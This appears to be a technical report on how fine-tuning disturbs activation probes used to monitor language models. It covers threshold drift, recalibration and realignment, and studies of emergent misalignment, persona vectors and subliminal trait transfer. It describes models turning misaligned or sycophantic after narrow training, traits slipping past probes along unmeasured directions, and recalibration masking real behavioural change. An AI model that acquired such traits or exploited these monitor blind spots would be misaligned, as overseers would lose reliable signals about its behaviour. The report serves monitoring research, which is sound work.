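The researchers registered their predictions for the last nine updates before scoring them. They tested each update at seven layer settings, which gave 63 cases. The two-quantity model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when using the shift in the mean alone. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-quantity model succeeded in 77.3% and the shift alone in 40.9%.

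The spread of the scores matters because drift varies by input. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their standard deviation, so any change in the standard deviation must come from the input-specific part of the drift. Subtracting the average shift would therefore leave some thresholds wrong.

The model explains the changes but doesn't predict them, because it uses the new mean and spread of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

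### A check that needs no new labels

A developer can turn the same idea into a check. It requires the benign prompts that originally set the threshold and one pass of those prompts through the updated model. The check compares two normal distributions at the threshold:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

It raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, $G$ is 4.8.

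Shire and Kim tried this at every second layer in the first nine tests, giving 156 cases. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases found | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
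| Fall in AUC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting works about as well as the normal approximation, but both methods produce errors. At a rate of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts score above the threshold, and chance moves that count by about three. Cases close to a doubling or halving can easily be misclassified.

The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detects almost any difference between the old and new scores. It flagged nearly half the undamaged cases because the distribution of scores can change without affecting the share above the threshold.

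### Safety training moves a safety probe further

In their nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, Shire and Kim compared training on safety-oriented data (PKU-SafeRLHF) with training on general instructions (Alpaca) for the same number of steps. The error in the table is the typical factor, across the layers, by which the false-positive rate was above or below its 1% target. The other columns describe how the average benign activation moved at layer 12, with each coordinate divided by its original standard deviation. Multiplying the length of the shift by its cosine with the probe direction gives the movement along the probe.

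| Training data | Steps | Typical error | Length of shift | Cosine with probe | Movement along probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1.6 times | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1.4 times | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 10.4 times | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 4.6 times | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 |

The shifts from safety training were longer than the Alpaca shifts, but their direction explained most of the difference in how the threshold was affected. Only about 4% of the length of each safety shift lay along the probe, but that was enough to disrupt the threshold. The Alpaca shifts were, if anything, closer to perpendicular to the probe than a random direction typically is.

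The pattern was similar at 400 steps and with a second safety dataset, HH-harmless, although some of that dataset's conversations contained the test prompts. The errors were largest after 25 steps for all three datasets, so stopping early wouldn't have kept the threshold accurate. Each dataset had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

Shire and Kim suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves benign prompts toward the harmful end of the probe. The result also shows the limits of a neutral control. A developer who used the Alpaca run as the control for the safety run would correctly attribute almost all of the movement along the probe to the safety data, but wouldn't know whether the model treats harmful requests differently or has merely seen more text on the subject.

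### Resetting the threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose a new threshold:

1. Run a set of known benign prompts through the updated model.
2. Score them with the frozen probe.
3. Set the threshold so that the desired share, such as 1%, scores at or above it.

In the first nine tests by Shire and Kim, resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting it can't restore the detection rate if the classes have moved closer together. After the worst Mistral update, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

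The prompts must resemble those the probe will be used on, and someone must have checked that they are benign. Labels from before the update remain valid.

A variant uses unlabelled prompts from real users. It measures the share that scored above the old threshold on the original model, then sets a new threshold that gives the same share on the updated model. When 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update, false positives stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times their target.

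### Re-centring the activations

Many probes standardize each coordinate of an activation before scoring it, by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation. Re-centring replaces the stored mean with one measured on the updated model. If every activation has moved by $c$, the mean has moved by $c$ too, so subtracting the new mean cancels the shift. Replacing the standard deviations as well corrects for changes in the spread of each coordinate. The probe's weights and threshold stay the same.

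The new mean has to come from the same mix of inputs as the old one. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. When they measured the new mean and standard deviations on those same prompts, false positives were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. When they instead used 1,000 prompts, only 1% of them harmful, false positives were 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other.

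This error can occur even if the model hasn't changed. In the worked example, the benign mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 2, so a balanced set has a mean of 1. If the probe was calibrated by subtracting 1, subtracting the benign-only mean of 0 instead makes every score too high by 1 and raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9.2%.

A probe that only projects activations onto a trait direction has no stored mean, so the equivalent correction is to subtract each model's average reading over a fixed set of neutral prompts from that model's readings.

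### Mapping new activations onto old ones

A new threshold or mean can't repair a ranking that has suffered because the trait direction rotated. Realignment can, by translating the updated model's activations into the original model's coordinates before the frozen probe reads them. It takes a set of prompts that need no labels and runs them through both models. With $h_i$ for the old activation on prompt $i$ and $h'_i$ for the new one, ridge regression finds the matrix $A$ and offset $b$ that minimize

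$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i + b - h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the entries of $A$, so the map is less likely to fit noise in a small set of prompts. Another version, the orthogonal Procrustes map, allows only rotations and reflections, plus an offset.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations from the benchmark in which fine-tuning had often damaged probes. He ordered five options from least to most work: doing nothing, realignment, recalibrating the scores, training on a few labels, and full retraining. He counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

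Of the 216 probes, 105 needed no repair. Realignment succeeded for all of the other 111:

| Task | Probes repaired, of 54 | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 | AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally |
| Harmful requests | 27 | AUC of 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally |
| High-stakes situations | 24 | – |
| Requests to refuse | 9 | – |

The criterion is lenient. A probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 would count as repaired at 0.71. But the AUCs for personal information and harmful requests recovered almost fully, so the leniency doesn't explain those results. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompt pairs. Both made the probes much worse, so the benefit depends on matching each prompt's activations in the two models.

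The finding that no probe needed score recalibration is less informative, because repair was judged by AUC. Recalibration normally preserves the order of the scores, so it can't raise the AUC. AUC also ignores the zero point, so a probe can count as repaired while its threshold is badly wrong.

Shire and Kim applied realignment to their 18 tests and nine LoRA runs, keeping the original threshold. The AUC was acceptable in every case, both with and without realignment. The false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when realignment used ridge regression, and in 13 when it used the Procrustes map.

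This may be because ridge regression pulls its estimates toward the average, which changes the spread of the scores. In the normal example, a spread just 10% narrower would cut a 1% false-positive rate to about 0.5%. The researchers tested this explanation and got mixed results. Whatever the reason, a developer who realigns a probe should also measure its false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

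### Refitting the probe with labels

A developer with labelled examples can run them through the updated model and fit a new probe, which corrects both a rotated direction and a moved zero point. Refitting restored nearly all of the lost AUC in Duan's tests. In the tests by Shire and Kim, where the AUC had barely fallen, refitting changed it by a median of 0.002.

Trait directions built from system prompts are easy to refit because the instructions supply the labels. But the labels describe the instructions, and a fine-tuned model may follow the same instructions differently. A model trained on evasive transcripts might still be somewhat evasive under a system prompt with instructions to be honest. The refitted direction would then measure the difference in how the new model responds to two instructions, which may not be what the old direction measured.

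### Comparing inputs with anchor examples

Another approach avoids the model's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For an activation $h$ and anchor activations $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the probe's input is the list of angles

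$$r_i = \arccos\!\left(\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. The angles can be computed from one layer's activations (the "local" version) or from the activations of several layers joined into one long vector (the "global" version).

To test the method after fine-tuning, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 chat models to recognize unsafe requests from XSTest. They then trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on 256 or 512 refusal examples and applied the probes unchanged, using the original model's anchor activations. The table gives the range of average AUC losses across these four kinds of update, in hundredths.

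| Model | Standard probe | Local anchors | Global anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

Global anchors protected the probes well, especially in the larger model. Local anchors helped in the smaller model but usually made the probes worse in the larger one. The global probe also combines six layers, while the other two columns show the average result of six single-layer probes. Much of the global probe's advantage may therefore come from combining layers rather than from the anchors.

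The standard probes' losses were larger than in Duan's study, which found a negligible median loss with the same requests, 7B model and layers. So even on XSTest, the outcome seems to depend on how the adapter was trained.

Running the anchors through the updated model as well means that any shift affects both sides of the comparison. This leaves the angles unchanged if all activations rotate together, but not if they all shift by a constant vector. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are 90° apart, but adding $(1, 1)$ to both gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which are only 37° apart. In the experiments, updating the anchors usually helped the local probes, but it made the global probes worse in all four settings with 512 training examples.

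Bakker and Louizos judged these updates by AUC alone, so it is unclear whether a fixed threshold would still have worked. Their experiments on moving probes between different models suggest caution. When they moved a probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct, its AUC fell from 81.8% to 78.0%, but the share of correct solutions it identified at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49.1% to 38.7%.

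### How recalibration can hide a real change

When fine-tuning shifts the scores of a probe that screens prompts for harm, the shift is usually unwanted, because changing the model doesn't make a prompt more harmful. Correcting for the shift can repair that probe. But a trait probe is supposed to detect changes in the model itself, and the same correction can remove the change it is meant to detect.

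In the customer-service example, re-centring on the same neutral prompts would remove the whole fall in the honesty reading, including any part due to a real loss of honesty. Realignment does the same on the prompts used to fit the map. The best offset is $b = \mu - A\mu'$, where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average activations before and after fine-tuning, and the average mapped activation is therefore

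$$A\mu' + b = A\mu' + \mu - A\mu' = \mu$$

Any probe that reads the mapped activations will report the same average as before fine-tuning, whether or not the model has become less honest.

Differences between kinds of input can remain after re-centring. Suppose the honesty reading falls by 4 on refund complaints and stays the same on recipes. If the prompts are half of each kind, re-centring adds 2 to every reading, so the reading appears to fall by 2 on complaints and rise by 2 on recipes. The gap of 4 remains, but the rise on recipes is an artefact. If the loss of honesty were the same on every input, re-centring would hide it completely.

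Resetting a threshold on unlabelled data has a similar effect. Shire and Kim tested the variant that keeps the flagged share constant by raising the proportion of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% at the time of the update. The method raised the threshold, as it would to correct for drift. On one dataset, the probes then detected between 20% and 23% of harmful prompts, roughly half the share they had detected before the updates. Likewise, a company that always flagged the 1% of answers with the lowest honesty readings would still flag 1% after fine-tuning, however many answers were now dishonest.

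Refitting with system prompts can hide a real change in a less obvious way. Before fine-tuning, the mean reading was 8 under honest system prompts and 2 under dishonest ones, with neutral prompts halfway between at 5. Suppose the model becomes less honest, so that honest prompts now give 5, dishonest ones still give 2, and neutral ones give 3.5. The frozen probe shows the neutral reading falling by 1.5. A refitted probe with its zero point midway between the classes would move that point from 5 to 3.5, so neutral prompts would again appear halfway between them.

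The refitted direction may also differ because the model is playing a different character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the direction extracted for a trait, such as assertiveness, varies with the persona the model is prompted to play and differs from the direction extracted from the default assistant. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well the directions worked for steering and as probes.

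Those personas came from prompts, so the finding doesn't show that fine-tuning has the same effect. But fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts could plausibly make a service agent the model's default character. The refitted honesty direction would then describe honesty in that role, and its angle to the original direction would partly measure the change of role. To check this, the company could use a system prompt to make the original model act as a service agent, then extract the honesty direction again. If this direction is closer to the refitted one than the original direction is, at least part of the rotation probably comes from the role. In that case, the company shouldn't compare readings from the frozen and refitted probes as if they were on the same scale.

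## Whether a changed reading means a changed trait

Suppose the customer-service company has checked its honesty probe on labelled examples. In the adapted model, the probe still ranks honest answers above dishonest ones, and both kinds score about as they did before. Yet the average reading on neutral prompts is 2 lower. The company could make three claims about this fall, and each needs its own evidence:

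- **The reading correlates with behaviour.** Among many fine-tuned models, those with lower honesty readings also give less honest answers. Testing this takes a varied set of fine-tuning runs, including benign ones, with a reading and a behavioural score for each.
- **The reading predicts behaviour in a new run.** Testing this takes a rule fixed in advance and fine-tuned models that played no part in choosing it.
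- **The shift along the direction causes the behaviour.** Testing this takes an experiment that changes the shift, leaves the rest of the model alone as far as possible, and measures what the model then does.

A probe's reading can predict behaviour even if the shift in activations it measures doesn't cause that behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on evasive transcripts might move activations along the honesty direction and separately train the model to mislead. The reading would then be a useful warning sign, which may be enough for monitoring, but undoing the shift wouldn't make the model honest. Prediction alone isn't enough for a company that wants to repair the model by steering, or to rely on the reading after an untested kind of training.

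### Persona vectors across many fine-tuning runs

The best-known evidence of correlation comes from Chen and others (2025), who studied persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed each vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't.

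Three datasets were designed to teach the traits directly. Five more each contained flawed answers in one area: medicine, code, maths (two datasets) and political opinions. Each dataset came in a normal version and two versions with increasingly bad answers, making 24 in all. Surprisingly, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

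The researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a set of evaluation questions, before and after fine-tuning. They measured the shift by projecting the difference between the two averages onto the persona vector, which gives $c \cdot d$ for those questions. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. The shift along a trait's vector correlated with the expression of that trait at 0.76 to 0.97, but it also correlated with the expression of other traits at 0.34 to 0.86.

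### How much of the correlation could be drift size

Those cross-trait correlations may arise because the vectors partly measure how much the model has changed overall. Worse training data may cause a larger drift, which will move most trait readings further. If worse data also makes the model behave worse in every respect, any trait's reading will correlate with any trait's expression.

A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for such a common factor. Let $x$ be the shift along the trait's own vector, $y$ the trait's expression, and $z$ the length of the drift:

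$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If $r_{xy}$ is 0.9 and both correlations with drift length ($r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$) are 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.84, so drift length explains little of $r_{xy}$. If $r_{xy}$ is 0.8, $r_{xz}$ is 0.9 and $r_{yz}$ is 0.75, the partial correlation is only 0.43. The correlation ranges in the persona-vector study are compatible with either case. Part of the cross-trait correlation must also reflect real changes in several traits, since some of the datasets taught several bad traits at once.

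Another way to account for drift size is to divide the shift by the drift's length, which gives the cosine between the drift and the trait direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-32B after training on insecure code. The trait direction is the difference of means between misaligned and aligned responses.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of drift with misalignment direction |
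|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The raw reading rose by 15.1 under rank-1 LoRA and fell by 16.1 under full fine-tuning. These changes are similar in size, but the drift was 88 units long under LoRA and about 154 under full fine-tuning, so the LoRA drift was more closely aligned with the trait direction than the full fine-tuning drift was opposed to it.

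Secure code was the benign control. LoRA training on it produced a cosine near zero, so the positive shift after LoRA training on insecure code seems to come from the insecure content. Full fine-tuning moved the chat model against the direction by nearly the same amount on both datasets (average cosines of −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code), so that fall is generic drift rather than an effect of anything in the data.

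Drake and Eberstadt derived the direction from LoRA models trained on insecure code, then measured drift in some of the same models, which biases the cosine for those models towards positive values. However, the shift recurred across five training seeds, at about 8 units for insecure code and less than 1 for secure code.

In the same study, every fine-tuned version of the chat model moved strongly back toward the base model, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code and regardless of the training method. The cosine between each version's drift and the difference between the two original models (chat minus base) was −0.75 to −0.80. A trait direction that overlaps with this difference would show a large change after almost any fine-tuning.

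### Predicting a run that hasn't happened yet

Chen and others also tested whether they could predict a change in a trait from the training data. Before training, they measured how far the activations on the training answers lay from those on the model's own answers, along a persona vector. They used this score to pick samples from a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on low-scoring samples usually showed less. High-scoring samples still had an effect after a language model had filtered out those that openly showed the trait.

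Choosing the data by its score and then looking at the outcome gives better evidence than a correlation over finished runs. But it doesn't establish that the shift causes the behaviour, since high-scoring conversations may differ from the rest in other ways.

A forecast can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct questions that each had one misaligned and one aligned answer, and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Nadaf used only the first training step to estimate how much fine-tuning would raise the margin on each group of questions. The estimates correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80.

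One dataset contained insecure code, and the other contained the same code presented as teaching material. An estimate made from one dataset predicted the changes after training on the other dataset nearly as well as it did for its own. So the estimate mostly showed which questions were easily affected by training, and very little about which training was harmful. The first training step on harmless chat pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code did.

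In another of these experiments, a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (natural-log units), while a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115. A judge model classed 26.9% of answers as misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one. The harmless mixture therefore produced a rise about 90% as large, but almost no misaligned answers.

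### Steering after training and during training

A causal claim needs an intervention, and Chen and others tried two. In the first, they subtracted a trait's persona vector from the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. This weakened the trait, but the model also did worse on MMLU. In the second, they added the vector during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards. These models mostly did not acquire the trait, and their MMLU scores dropped little or not at all.

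It seems odd that adding an evil vector would prevent evil, but a simple example makes it plausible. Suppose the training data favours activations with a value of 4 along the trait direction, and the original model has a value of 0:

| During training, the researchers | The weights learn a shift of | Value after steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 4 | 4 |
| add 4 | 0 | 0 |
| subtract 3 | 7 | 7 |

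If the last row is correct, steering away from a bad trait during training can make the trait worse. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they fully fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions did not raise it. The result held across three training seeds.

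Together, these findings are good evidence that the direction matters to what a model learns, but they don't settle how much the finished model's behaviour depends on its shift along the direction. Testing that requires intervening on the finished model. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from a finished model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. They also took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This had a small but real effect, as 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

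### Holding one trait in place

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) tested an intervention that prevents the drift itself. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. A "teacher" model with a system prompt about loving owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out recognizable traces of the prompt, then fine-tune a "student" on the numbers. The student is a copy of the same model without the prompt. After fine-tuning, the student names owls more often when asked about animals. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the trait, so a measure of the student's drift would be particularly useful.

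Their trait coordinate comes from the model's output probabilities, unlike a reading from the residual stream. They give the model fixed questions with several candidate answers each, some naming the owl and others naming different animals, and record the average log-probability per token of every answer. Comparing the original model's results under owl-loving and neutral system prompts gives a weight for each answer. With $w$ for the weights, $\ell$ for the original model's log-probabilities and $\ell'$ for the student's, the drift is

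$$\delta = w \cdot (\ell' - \ell)$$

The penalty, called corridor regularization, leaves small drifts alone and punishes larger ones in either direction:

$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau - \delta)^2\right]$$

The researchers set $\tau$ from how much the questions vary in the original model and used $\lambda = 0.05$. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a drift of 0.05 would add nothing to the training loss, while a drift of 2.1 would add $0.05 \times (2.1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.2$.

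In the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of answers that mention owls from 1.1% to 30.7%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it only to 1.7%. In a second experiment, the teacher was prompted to behave in misaligned ways, and the penalty cut the student's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. The students still learned the number task almost perfectly. A general penalty on changes to the model's outputs could match that reduction only by lowering accuracy on the task by roughly 12 percentage points.

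### Why the shuffled labels matter

A penalty may prevent a trait just by restricting training, regardless of which direction it penalizes. To test for this, Liu and colleagues ran two controls in the owl experiment. One penalized drift along a random direction perpendicular to the owl coordinate. The other penalized drift along a coordinate built from the same prompts with the animal labels shuffled. Each result is an average over three seeds.

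| Training | Drift on the owl coordinate | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| Penalty on the owl coordinate | 0.005 | 2.0% |
| Penalty on a random direction | 3.85 | 13.0% |
| Penalty on the shuffled-label coordinate | 1.91 | 2.6% |

The random-direction penalty failed, as expected, leaving 83% of the rise in owl answers over the original model's 1.1%. The shuffled-label penalty should also have failed if only the owl coordinate mattered, but it left 10% of the rise, compared with 6% for the owl penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore claim specificity mainly for the drift, where the owl penalty was clearly the most effective.

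The shuffled coordinate might still overlap with the real one. It uses the same questions and answers, and shuffling a handful of animal names can easily leave some of the owl contrast in place. The shuffled penalty did reduce the owl drift by 77%. Behaviour may also change only once the drift is large enough. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, a student with a drift of about 3 gave owl answers less than 1% of the time, while one with a drift of 6.7 gave them 16% of the time. If so, the shuffled penalty worked because it happened to hold back most of the relevant drift, and the owl coordinate could still be the cause.

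Alternatively, any penalty that keeps the model's probabilities for animal names near their original values might prevent it from developing a new favourite animal. The random direction may have been too unrelated to animals to rule this out. In that case, the experiment would only be evidence that a model can't develop a new favourite while its opinions about animals stay fixed, which is unsurprising and gives little evidence for a specific owl direction.

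The existing controls don't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would shuffle the labels many times and measure how much each resulting coordinate overlaps with the real one. If the effect depends on the owl coordinate, shuffled coordinates that overlap little with it should have little effect on owl answers.

Owl transfer also varies a lot between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 30.7% in the main experiment and 15.4% in this one, and the three seeds of the main experiment had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. This variation is too small to explain the contrast with 2%, but it makes the smaller difference between 15.4% and 13.0% uninformative.

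### When the coordinate and the behaviour part ways

Drift and behaviour moved together closely when the owl teacher and student were both based on Qwen. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other kinds of training data, including maths solutions and program code, and ranking the students by owl drift gave the same order as ranking them by preference for owls. Drift ranged from −0.9 to +11.8, and preference from 0.4% to 18.7%.

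In other cases, changes in the coordinate matched the model's behavior much less closely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training for a tiger preference moved the tiger coordinate by 4.7 on average, yet the model mentioned tigers less than 1% of the time. Two other Llama students, trained on data from misaligned Qwen and Gemma teachers, drifted further along the misalignment coordinate than a student with a Llama teacher, but all three gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The drift may have been too small to affect free-form answers, or the coordinate may have measured something those answers don't depend on.

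A trait can also change while its probe reading stays steady. Nadaf reports that Chen and others penalized the shift along a trait direction during fine-tuning, and the model learned the trait along other directions. Such a penalty pushes training toward changes the probe doesn't measure, so a steady reading is then poor evidence that the trait hasn't changed.

### Removing a persona subspace

In July 2026, Nadaf ran the most thorough causal test so far of whether emergent misalignment uses a representation that exists before fine-tuning. The test looked for that representation in the original model, so the result can't be an artefact of the fine-tuned models.

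Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote answers to questions in medicine, finance, sport and programming. It then processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and once after one describing a careful writer. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations reflects what the prompt said about the writer. For each domain, the main directions of these differences formed a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers. The subspaces for the four domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

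During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf removed the subspace from the residual stream at every step:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The removal sets the components in that subspace to zero whatever the weights are, so training can't compensate by producing a larger shift, as it can when steering adds a fixed amount. Nadaf stopped the removal before testing the model.

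| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Published misaligned model, unchanged | 27.9% |
| Persona subspace removed from that model while it answers | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed from that model while it answers | 28.2% |

The rate also stayed at or very near zero with a second pass through the data and with a dataset about extreme sports. But removing the subspace from a finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment (95% interval: 17% to 52%). The model may express the trait in other ways once it has learned it, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Either way, even if blocking a direction prevents a trait, the final shift along that direction may not account for all of the trait.

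Nadaf also added the main persona direction to the original model without any fine-tuning. When the addition was 10% of the typical activation length, none of the answers were misaligned. The misalignment rate rose to 5.6% at 20% of that length and 45.4% at 30%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so the measured misalignment rate fell sharply even though most of the coherent answers were misaligned. Without the coherence check, the model might have seemed to recover at 50%.

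### What the random subspaces leave open

A random subspace of the same size is a weak control. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length, so removing them changes very little. The persona subspace contains a much larger share, so removing it might have a larger effect simply because the model uses those directions heavily. Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacks a control matched for use, and that the random result comes from a single subspace shared by all the training seeds.

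The same problem affects random vectors of equal length, which disrupted the model much less than the persona direction did. At the 50% dose, 87% of answers stayed coherent with a random vector added, compared with fewer than 5% with the persona direction. A stricter comparison would use directions that account for as much of the activation but represent something else, such as formality.

Removing the subspace during training may have blocked the step from bad financial advice to general misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all. The model was fine-tuned to give reckless financial advice and normally did so in 90% of the relevant answers, but it did so in none when the subspace was removed. Nadaf had required beforehand that this narrow behaviour survive to within 5 percentage points, and it didn't. Removing the subspace during harmless fine-tuning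 left that model's answers acceptable, but the same alignment score measured both outcomes, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Several of the results were null:

- Preventing the weights from changing along the persona subspace had no effect, with 26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7% without the restriction.
- Subtracting the persona component from finished adapters didn't reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the change in the weights.
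- Nadaf also removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. The edited model became misaligned at the same injected dose as before, and about 97% of its persona subspace had re-formed in the directions that the edit had cleared.
- Training on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material (1.8–5.2% against 4.5–8.0%), so the best-known contrast in emergent misalignment was missing from this model.

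The weight results make sense if the frozen layers turn what an adapter writes into movement along other directions. Searching an adapter's weights for a trait direction therefore can't replace measuring activations. But Nadaf tested only one way of translating the subspace into a weight edit, so other edits might still work.

### Designing a causal test

The experiments so far mostly ask whether a direction *can* produce a behaviour. To interpret a changed reading, the company needs to know whether the shift in its own model *did*. The intervention should therefore match the measured shift in size. With $h$ for an activation in the original model and $h'$ for one in the adapted model, the company would run both of these:

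$$h' \leftarrow h' - (c \cdot d)\,d \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot d)\,d$$

Since $c \cdot d = -2$, the company would add $2d$ to the adapted model's activations, which restores the old average reading, and subtract $2d$ from the original model's. If typical activations have a length of 100, this is a dose of 2%. In Nadaf's experiment, even a 10% dose had no visible effect, while a 30% dose had a dramatic effect. So a direction can have a strong effect at high doses even if the shift in a particular model is too small to matter.

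The comparison needs many random directions of the same length. With only 19, a trait direction with no special effect still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. The company should also include a few heavily used directions unrelated to honesty, because random ones may be too easy to beat. It should score honesty from the model's answers, without using the probe, and check fluency and general ability at every dose. It should also read the probe at later layers, which may partly undo the intervention or rebuild the shift.

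If the controls have little effect and the answers stay fluent, the two interventions have four possible outcomes:

| Restoring the adapted model's reading | Lowering the original model's reading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it more honest | Makes it less honest | The shift is a cause, and can act on its own |
| Makes it more honest | Has no effect | The shift matters only together with other changes |
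| Has no effect | Makes it less honest | The shift can cause dishonesty, but the adapted model doesn't depend on it |
| Has no effect | Has no effect | There is no evidence that the shift affects honesty |

The intervention will probably have only a partial effect. In one case, removing the persona subspace from the finished model eliminated a third of its misalignment. If the effect is partial, the company should report what share of the lost honesty the intervention restores, with an uncertainty interval.

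Even a clear result may not be specific to honesty, because trait directions overlap. Adding $2d$ could also raise the harmlessness reading, and the model might then mislead customers less because it is more careful about harm. To check, the company could repeat the test with only the part of the honesty direction that is perpendicular to the harmlessness direction. Nadaf did something similar after finding that the persona subspace overlapped with the direction for the model's usual assistant character. Removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction still prevented all of the misalignment.

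## Attributing a changed reading step by step

To estimate how much of a changed reading comes from the content of the training data, a developer can subtract the change in a matched benign control from the change in the model of interest. With $R$ for a reading averaged over a fixed set of prompts,

$$\text{targeted change} = (R_{target} - R_{original}) - (R_{control} - R_{original}) = R_{target} - R_{control}$$

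The original model's reading cancels out of the difference between the target and control runs because both start from that model. The reading is still useful for telling apart cases that give the same difference. A difference of −0.6 could mean that the target's reading fell by 0.6, that the control's rose by 0.6, or that both fell and the target's fell by 0.6 more.

The same subtraction works for behaviour. Applying it to the shifts in dangerous content that Domingues and colleagues measured gives an effect of 0.191 for the harmful completions.

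### What the subtraction assumes

Let $g$ be the effect of generic drift on the reading and $t$ the effect of the trait-relevant content. The target run changes by $g + t$ and the control by $g$, so the difference is $t$, but only under four assumptions:

- Equal dose: both runs involve the same amount and kind of training.
- Additive effects: the content adds to generic drift without making it larger or smaller.
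- A clean control: the benign data don't push the trait in either direction.
- A valid probe: a difference of one unit means the same thing in both adapted models.

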